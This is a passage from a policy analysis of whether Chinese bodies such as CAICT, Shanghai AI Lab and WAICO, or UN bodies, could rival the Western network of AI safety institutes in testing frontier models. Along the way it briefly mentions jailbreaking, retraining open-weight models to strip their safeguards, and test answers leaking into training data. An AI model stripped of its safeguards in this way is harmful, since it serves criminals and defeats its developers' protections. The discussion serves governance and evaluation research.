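| Shanghai AI Lab | February 2026 | Five severe risks | 13 | 5 |
| Tsinghua and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | November 2026 | Loss of control | 13 | 3 |

In October 2025, AI Frontiers judged Chinese risk evaluation far less mature than the American and British work, but noted that Shanghai AI Lab now studied similar risks by similar methods and used the British institute's testing software. Chinese researchers have published a good deal since, including the Shanghai and Tsinghua studies. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a new set of tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

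Chinese testers have published less that would reassure a foreign government about biological and chemical weapons. Shanghai AI Lab said in 2025 that it needed more detailed work to reach firm conclusions about those risks, and they were not among the five it updated in 2026. Some of this work may be secret, as it is in Western countries. A shortage of money and computing power may also limit testing. People interviewed for the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* argued that American chip restrictions leave Chinese companies with fewer resources for it. This is plausible, though those companies have an interest in saying so.

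### Access to open and closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the main benefits of openness, because regulators, universities and campaign groups can check a developer's claims. Testers can also do what a determined criminal would, such as retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is usually impossible through a company's website.

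The availability of Chinese models for download gives a Chinese-led regime no advantage over the Network, since the British institute can download them as easily as CAICT can. Small countries benefit only to a limited extent, because a ministry with a few AI staff is unlikely to have the hardware to run a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House.

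Testing a model after its release may also come too late. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer cannot take back an open-weight model, so a tester who discovers a week later that it helps people make weapons can only issue a warning. Testing before release depends on the developer's cooperation. Chinese testers can presumably get this more easily from Chinese companies, but they may not have a right to it. In an interview cited by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

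Closed American models are harder for Chinese institutions to test. They can use the public versions, as Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua probably did, but these come with the company's safeguards. To test a model before its release, or without its safeguards, they would need help from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies have strong commercial reasons to refuse, and the US government might stop them if they agreed.

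Even public access isn't secure. In June 2026, Washington briefly restricted foreigners' use of two Anthropic models, which *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) identifies as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The November study by Huang and colleagues includes neither, and the three American models it did test were already in Shanghai AI Lab's February update. Academic publishing is slow, so this doesn't prove that the researchers lacked access, but a regime that assessed American models many months late would be of little use to a regulator.

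China may also restrict foreign access to its own best models. Officials discussed the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu), according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chan reports that the draft would let China restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

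The proposal is milder than it looks. According to AsiaOne, the proposal excludes technology that is already public and models that foreigners use through websites, apps or APIs (connections that let a customer's software send requests to a model). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) adds that open-source releases would get automatic licences. On 22 October, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. The account also said that AI companies could carry on with commercialisation "as usual", as quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Analysts in the state newspaper Global Times also said the rules would not impede international exchange (*China adds 40 technologies in AI,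 biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

For most customers, that is probably true. Testers would lose more because they need the weights to retrain a model or study its internal workings. If China's strongest models became available only online, testers in Brazil or Kenya would depend on Alibaba or Moonshot much as they now depend on OpenAI. The size limit would also affect the most capable models, which are often the most important to test. How much testers lose depends largely on how readily the ministries grant licences. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November.

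### Are the testers independent?

CAICT works closely with the companies it tests. It recruits them through an industry alliance, which published safety commitments from 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, in December 2024. Most of the results CAICT has reported leave out the models' names, so a foreign buyer often can't tell which Chinese model failed.

Ties like these are common in China. An institute under the industry ministry invited companies to help build another safety benchmark, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote its open-weight framework with Z.ai, whose models the framework would apply to. Z.ai grew out of research at Tsinghua, and one of its models was among the 13 that Huang and colleagues tested.

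None of this shows that any result is wrong. The American and British institutes also need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models. Chinese testers have also published findings that embarrass Chinese companies. Huang and colleagues found consistently lower failure rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 than for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and CAICT gave both of its "high risk" ratings to Chinese models. It would be fair to ask CAICT to name every model it tests and publish its methods, so that outsiders could repeat the tests on open-weight models.

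The testers' ties to the Chinese state are a more serious problem. CAICT belongs to a ministry whose job is to promote Chinese industry. The Asia Society's interviews indicate that the authorities still care most about information security and content, and that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority.

Political control affects what the tests measure. According to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, CAICT's Fangsheng testing platform checks answers for violent content and gender bias, but also for "public order and morality". When CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 model, they found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of "content security risk". If CAICT reported each category separately, a foreign regulator could ignore the political score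 and use the rest, but a single overall grade would be much less useful.

### Judging WAICO by the standards applied to the Network

If WAICO started testing models, its most obvious weakness would be China's influence as host and as the signatory with by far the largest AI industry. It would be unfair to disqualify WAICO merely because China promotes its own interests there, since the American institute openly says it does the same in the Network. But the Network has several members with experienced testers who can check American claims, while China could become WAICO's main source of both models and testers. WAICO's unpublished voting and funding rules will therefore matter a great deal.

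In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objects to the principles behind WAICO. He argues that China's idea of multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", which frees governments from human rights law in how they run their digital systems. WAICO would spread this approach gradually by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks. Chatham House similarly says that China's demand for AI to remain under human control effectively means, within China, control by Communist Party bodies such as the internet regulator.

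A WAICO member might ask for a test of software that identifies protesters from street cameras. Testers could measure how often the software misidentified people, but a body committed to sovereignty would find it hard to say that police shouldn't use it at all. If WAICO certified such a system, it would risk failing Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that a legitimate institution not persist in violating basic rights. This worry is reasonable, but it is about the future, since WAICO has not certified anything.

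WAICO has more democratic consent than this criticism suggests, and such consent counts heavily in Buchanan and Keohane's standard. Belarus and Russia signed the agreement, but so did Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, all large democracies whose consent the Network lacks.

WAICO's Chinese supporters make representation their main argument. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, introducing its podcast *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), credits WAICO with strengthening the "representation and voice" of the Global South. Xi has said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Cameroon and Ethiopia gave more practical reasons for joining, mostly to do with development and partnerships.

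This is a good answer to the complaint that a few rich countries decide everything, but it does not address doubts about independence, because an organisation could represent dozens of governments fairly and still be lenient with its host country's companies.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, offers a different defence in the same collection, perhaps unintentionally. Blablová thinks it may be a mistake to see WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body, since it looks more like a way to group AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. If so, Caster's fears are premature. Caster also concedes that China's bid for leadership is so far "more aspirational than impactful". The sovereignty principle would also protect members from China. Malaysia could cite it to reject a Chinese test result, so any testing regime that WAICO ran would probably be voluntary, like the Network's.

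### Would members rely on Chinese tests?

The 5,000 training places that Xi promised come to 1,000 a year over five years. Even if all went to the 37 other countries that have signed the WAICO agreement, each would get only about 27 a year. There is no sign that the courses will teach people to test models. If some did, they could have a lasting effect in a small ministry, where two or three officials trained in CAICT's methods might decide how the whole government tested AI.

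Cheap Chinese models could also spread Chinese standards. Blablová suggests that norms may spread through infrastructure and models rather than through documents. This is quite likely for standards such as data formats, because a customer's software has to work with the supplier's. It is less likely for safety tests, because a hospital in Jakarta can run Qwen without knowing how CAICT assessed it.

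A government that depends on Chinese models has good reason to want a second opinion on their safety. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. If a model's weights are public, the government can hire a university or a foreign company to test it.

The supply of cheap models may not last, either. In the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero warns that open weights and fierce price competition leave Chinese developers with very little profit. If developers raised prices or stopped releasing their best models openly, China would lose some of the influence it gains from cheap, open models.

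Certificates are probably the most realistic way for Chinese tests to spread. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led programme, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for advanced AI. Most were better at setting up institutions than at evaluating models or verifying that developers kept their promises. A government in that position could easily write a tender that accepted a CAICT certificate, especially if the bidders were Chinese and the certificate cost it nothing. It would then rely on Chinese tests without having formally chosen a Chinese regime.

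No government outside China appears to have accepted a Chinese institution's verdict on a model. There is some interest in working with Chinese experts, since people from Smart Africa, the Arab ICT Organization and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team contributed to the World Internet Conference's report. The report calls for comparable evaluations and for testing tools that more countries can use. But contributing to it is a much smaller commitment than accepting a Chinese verdict, and the report does not represent the views of the institutions involved.

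### A rival venue rather than a rival regime

A rival testing regime would need its own methods, people to apply them and governments that accepted the results. That is much more than a rival venue for AI diplomacy needs, since governments only have to meet there, agree on projects and perhaps coordinate what they say at the UN.

The evidence so far points to a rival forum rather than a rival testing regime. WAICO has signatories but no tests, and no foreign government is known to rely on the Chinese evaluators' tests. The only published connection between WAICO and the evaluators is some overlap in the institutions and people attending the same Shanghai conference.

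Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published before WAICO existed, predicted that WAICO would replace the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety. That hasn't happened yet. In its account of the July workshop, the association still describes itself as representing China in exchanges with safety institutes around the world. Guests at the workshop included delegation members from Britain, the US, Singapore and South Korea, all of which belong to the Network, and the discussion covered mutual recognition of standards. Yao told them that open methods, shared standards and reproducible tests build trust. The experts most capable of running a rival regime seem to want the Network's testers to accept their work.

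That could change if WAICO's Council set up a working group on testing and staffed it from CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab. Government tenders that required a Chinese certificate would be an even better sign, because they would show that someone was relying on the tests.

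## Would UN bodies or partial Chinese participation win wider acceptance?

China and the countries in the Network all belong to the United Nations, as does almost every developing country. In August 2025 the UN created a scientific panel that reviews AI research and a yearly meeting at which governments discuss AI policy. Both have wide support, but neither can test a model. Smaller steps, such as British and Chinese testers running the same test on a model that anyone can download, would involve far fewer countries but reveal more about whose results deserve trust.

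### The Panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for both bodies. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, so the US did not vote against it at that stage.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government delegates. Each year they publish a report "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The report should be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do.

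The Panel has Chinese experts and a much larger share of members from developing countries than the Network does. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and China, Germany and the US have two each. Eight members come from African countries. Eighteen come from countries in the Network, counting every EU state, but none comes from Kenya, which is also in the Network. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

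The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups use it to compare policies, and its two co-chairs write a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must also consult governments on which areas of AI governance deserve priority. The General Assembly can reconsider both bodies' terms in the session that opens in September 2027.

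The resolution does not authorise either body to test models, commission tests or demand information from a company. The Panel can consult outside experts, so it could ask the British institute and Shanghai AI Lab for their findings and compare them in a report. The Panel has no means of rerunning the tests to check those findings.

Both bodies must also stay out of military matters. The Panel interprets this as excluding malicious uses of chemical and biological technology that concern the military. Weapons-related tests are a large part of safety institutes' work, and a UN programme of such tests would fit awkwardly within the same mandate.

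### The vote on the Panel's members

The US did object six months later, when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members. Its delegate insisted on a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that an American diplomat said Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The US also complained that the selection was not transparent. Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

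The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Members serve "in a personal capacity", but governments can still object to their affiliations. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, whom it accused of close ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

The vote divided the US from its partners in the Network. The EU, Australia, Canada and South Korea joined a statement welcoming the Panel. The British delegate asked the Panel's members to publish rules on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. The Network's own guidance lacks this kind of openness.

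China voted in favour and urged the Panel to treat capacity-building, which it also emphasises in WAICO, as a "core issue". The UN's summary of the debate does not record the Chinese delegate asking the Panel to do anything about testing.

Moving AI testing to the UN would therefore bring China in but could lose the US, where most of the leading AI companies are. The US government would probably give little weight to the Panel's judgement of an American model, no matter how many countries had voted for the Panel's members.

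### What the Panel has found about testing

The Panel published its first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July. The report says that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results the companies choose to share. It also says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

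The Panel also gives examples of failures that an English-language test would miss. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language, so safeguards designed around American bank fraud may not stop it. The Panel mentions national and regional safety institutes as one way for countries to learn to find such problems themselves.

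These findings come from existing research, as the mandate requires. For example, the claim that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill rests on the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio also chairs. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

The Panel lists the Network among bodies whose work it describes as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It calls a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks among companies, governments and scientists, and presents the platform as an addition to the existing bodies, not a replacement. The briefs the Panel has planned so far cover subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance tools work, but none is specifically about testing models.

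### What happened in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Given that turnout, the old figure of 118 countries outside AI governance looks badly dated, though one speaker repeated it on the second day.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions during the preparations. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The US took part despite its objections, but sent a White House adviser who spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

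The co-chairs' summary lists four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI is promising, but countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
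- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Nobody had to give anything up to agree to these, and none of them mentions testing models.

In the session on safe AI, co-chair Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica proposed "minimal viable interoperability", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*. Before the 2027 meeting, countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, incident reporting and ways to test models in many languages. They would also start working towards recognising each other's tests and audits.

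Even agreeing on shared terms is difficult. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys told the session that his firm had tried to use AI to match one set of rules to another, and failed. "Transparency" in an ISO standard meant that a model's decisions had to be explainable, whereas in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence, so a company could meet one requirement and still violate the other. Japan's delegate, Yoichi Iida, was more optimistic. When officials compared the G7's framework for advanced AI with ASEAN's, they found far more similarities than gaps.

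### What a UN testing service would need

Some people want the UN to do more than host discussions. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, propose a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework", which governments would negotiate over about two years as part of a wider agreement. The framework would set common testing methods, shared risk categories and disclosure rules for developers, but it would not create a UN laboratory. Another part of the agreement would offer templates for mutual recognition.

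The General Assembly asked the Panel only to review existing research. Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University, overstate its role when they describe it as validating safety data and defining test protocols. The Assembly could widen the mandate by majority vote, which the US cannot veto, but American companies could still refuse to cooperate.

The UN's advisory body made a more modest proposal in 2024 for an exchange where standards organisations, companies and others would keep a register of standards for measuring and evaluating AI. The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) already works on benchmarks through one of its standards groups, so a UN role in test methods could build on existing work.

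Running tests would be a much bigger undertaking. The UN would need a great deal of computing power and engineers who could keep up with the leading companies. The Panel notes that testers increasingly have to watch models carry out tasks in realistic environments, which cost far more to build than a set of test questions, and that few organisations have invested enough in them.

The UN could check other laboratories' work instead of building its own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does this by setting national laboratories regular proficiency tests, designating those that pass, and sending samples from the field to more than one of them. Both China and the US have designated laboratories. A UN office could send the same AI model to institutes in London, Shanghai and Nairobi and compare their results. But a treaty gives the OPCW inspection rights that no AI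 body has.

Getting access to unreleased models would be another obstacle. Chesterman points out that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments made commitments but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Even the US government relies on voluntary cooperation. Tanner and colleagues explain that under an executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before a release. A company that hesitates to show its model to its own government is unlikely to show it to an office with Russian and Chinese staff.

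The General Assembly also gave the Panel and the Dialogue no new regular budget. It told the Secretary-General to support them within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and companies. The resolution requires donors' names to be published, which is probably enough of a safeguard for a literature review. Voluntary contributions would be a poor way to pay for safety tests, because the companies with the most money to give would be the ones whose models the UN was testing.

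The hardest task would be getting rival governments to agree on how to handle dangerous findings. Suppose UN testers found that a Chinese open-weight model could help an amateur attack a power grid. Telling all 193 member states might spread the method, while telling only China and the US would recreate the small, exclusive group that critics dislike. If the testers told China first, American officials would want to know what Beijing did with the information before other governments received it.

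Chesterman writes that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution. Chesterman also argues that major new international institutions usually follow a crisis, so a serious accident could change that.

### Why wide membership doesn't make good tests

A government can accept a UN decision for reasons unrelated to the decision's technical quality. Its diplomats had a chance to object, and accepting the decision doesn't require siding with Washington or Beijing. A Ghanaian minister could defend a UN testing method in parliament more easily than an American one, even if UN staff had copied it from the American institute.

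None of this helps anyone find a dangerous capability in a model. That takes skilled people, and a body that must satisfy nearly everyone may not spend its money on them. The submissions before Geneva suggest that governments would rather have the UN help them build and use AI. That is a reasonable priority for a country with few data centres, but it means adding members wouldn't automatically increase support for testing.

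The Panel is geographically balanced and still includes many leading scientists, which shows that wide membership and expertise can go together, at least for reviewing research. But the day after the Geneva meeting, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three other researchers argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the Panel's independence. Dignum had moderated one of the meeting's discussions on safe AI.

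### The Secretary-General and WAICO

Ten days after opening the Dialogue in Geneva, Guterres was in Shanghai to "witness the signing ceremony" for WAICO, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026).

The UN Secretary-General's presence and his description of WAICO as a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative suggest that he considers WAICO compatible with the UN's own work. This helps China because governments deciding whether to sign can point to his attendance, and because it is harder to portray WAICO as an attempt to bypass the UN.

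WAICO is still not a UN body, and the Secretary-General can't commit member states to support it. He also didn't endorse any Chinese test, since WAICO has none. Xinhua reported that he told the Shanghai conference "every nation needs a seat at the table". That argument for open membership applies equally to a wider Network or the UN's Dialogue. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor may see WAICO differently.

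### Steps short of membership

If the UN can't test models and China can't join the Network, there are still several ways for Chinese experts to take part in some of the work. They would address different complaints:

| Step | China's absence | Developing countries' lack of voice | Doubt about test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observer status for China** | Partly | Only if they become observers too | No |
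| **Joint tests of open-weight models** | Partly | Only if their testers take part | Yes, for the models tested |
| **Protocols that anyone can run** | No | A little | Yes, where others can afford to run them |
| **A link between the Network and WAICO** | Partly | Partly | No |
| **Shared expert reports** | Partly | Partly | A little |

China could attend some of the Network's meetings and comment on drafts as an observer. Chinese experts at the San Francisco meetings and visitors from Network countries at the Shanghai workshop have already done something similar as individuals. But testers may speak less freely about their failures if a rival government is in the room, and a small group is worthwhile because it allows frank technical discussion. The Network could reduce this risk by inviting observers only to sessions on material it intends to publish.

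Joint tests of open-weight models would do the most to settle doubts about results, because no company has to grant access and each team can check the other's logs. CAICT, which tests models for China's industry ministry, has made a similar offer. At the ITU's Geneva summit in July 2026, it launched an initiative asking organisations worldwide to pool their testing skills and benchmarks, Tanner and colleagues report.

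A joint test needs enough tasks to separate real disagreement from luck. Suppose British and Chinese testers each run a model once on the same n tasks, and it has the same chance p of solving each one. Even if both teams do everything correctly, their scores will differ. In about 95% of cases the gap will be smaller than:

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

If p is 0.5, that comes to about 14 percentage points with 100 tasks and 4.4 points with 1,000. A Chinese score 10 points below the British one would therefore be no evidence that anyone had made a mistake or hidden something if there were 100 tasks, but with 1,000 it would be good evidence of a difference in method, and the teams could look for the cause in their logs.

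The main objection to joint testing is that sharing elicitation methods could help the other side's developers. This is a strong reason not to start with tests on cyberattacks or biology. The objection is much weaker for a test of whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Swahili, which Kenyan testers could take part in as equals.

Published protocols would go further than the Network's guide by including the exact tasks, prompts and marking rules. A university in Lagos or Chengdu could then repeat a test without asking permission. In Geneva, where she co-chaired the session on safe AI, Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI similarly called for more openness about the science, shared benchmarks and outside verification. But once a test is public, its answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory. The Panel observes that testers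 increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. They could publish the method and some sample questions, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever held the rest.

Finlay also wanted the Dialogue to link to the Network. A similar link between the Network and WAICO could simply involve exchanging draft guidance and sending a representative to each other's meetings. Kenya, which appears to belong to both, could start this informally. The link would let the Network's members hear from many developing countries at once, although through an organisation based in Shanghai. However, WAICO has no known testers. According to Tanner and colleagues, specialists at a closed discussion on 23 July called it more of an exercise in optics than a set of commitments. The Network would lend credibility to a body that has yet to do any technical work. CAICT or the Chinese safety association would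 be a more useful partner for now.

Chinese and Western scientists already work together on expert reports, through the International AI Safety Report and the Panel. These reports may also have influenced Chinese policy. Participants in the July discussion noted that the risk categories in the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. If the reports did influence that law, experts achieved some common ground without China joining anything. But a yearly review of published research comes too late to settle disputes about a newly released model, and it can't include results that governments keep secret.

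### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments could also address testing directly with each other. Their officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was significant but did not involve testing each other's models.

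Members of the Network were already making much closer arrangements. In April 2024 the American and British institutes promised to share test data and run joint exercises in which they try to make models misbehave, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Singapore signed an agreement with Britain that November, and Canada followed in June 2025.

The specialists who met in July 2026 doubted that the UN would achieve much on AI that autumn unless the US and China cooperated on specific problems. They suggested that the two countries work together on responding to incidents involving open-weight models and on reporting the risks AI poses to the financial system. They also thought mutual distrust was holding cooperation back, and that the two countries might adopt different standards for AI agents.

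An agreement on incidents would be easier to reach than one on testing, because neither side would have to reveal an unreleased model. It would still require some common methods. If criminals used a modified version of a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, officials in both countries would need to determine which version it was, what the criminals had changed and whether the original could have done the same thing. To answer the last question, American and Chinese testers would have to run the same tasks on the same model and believe each other's results.
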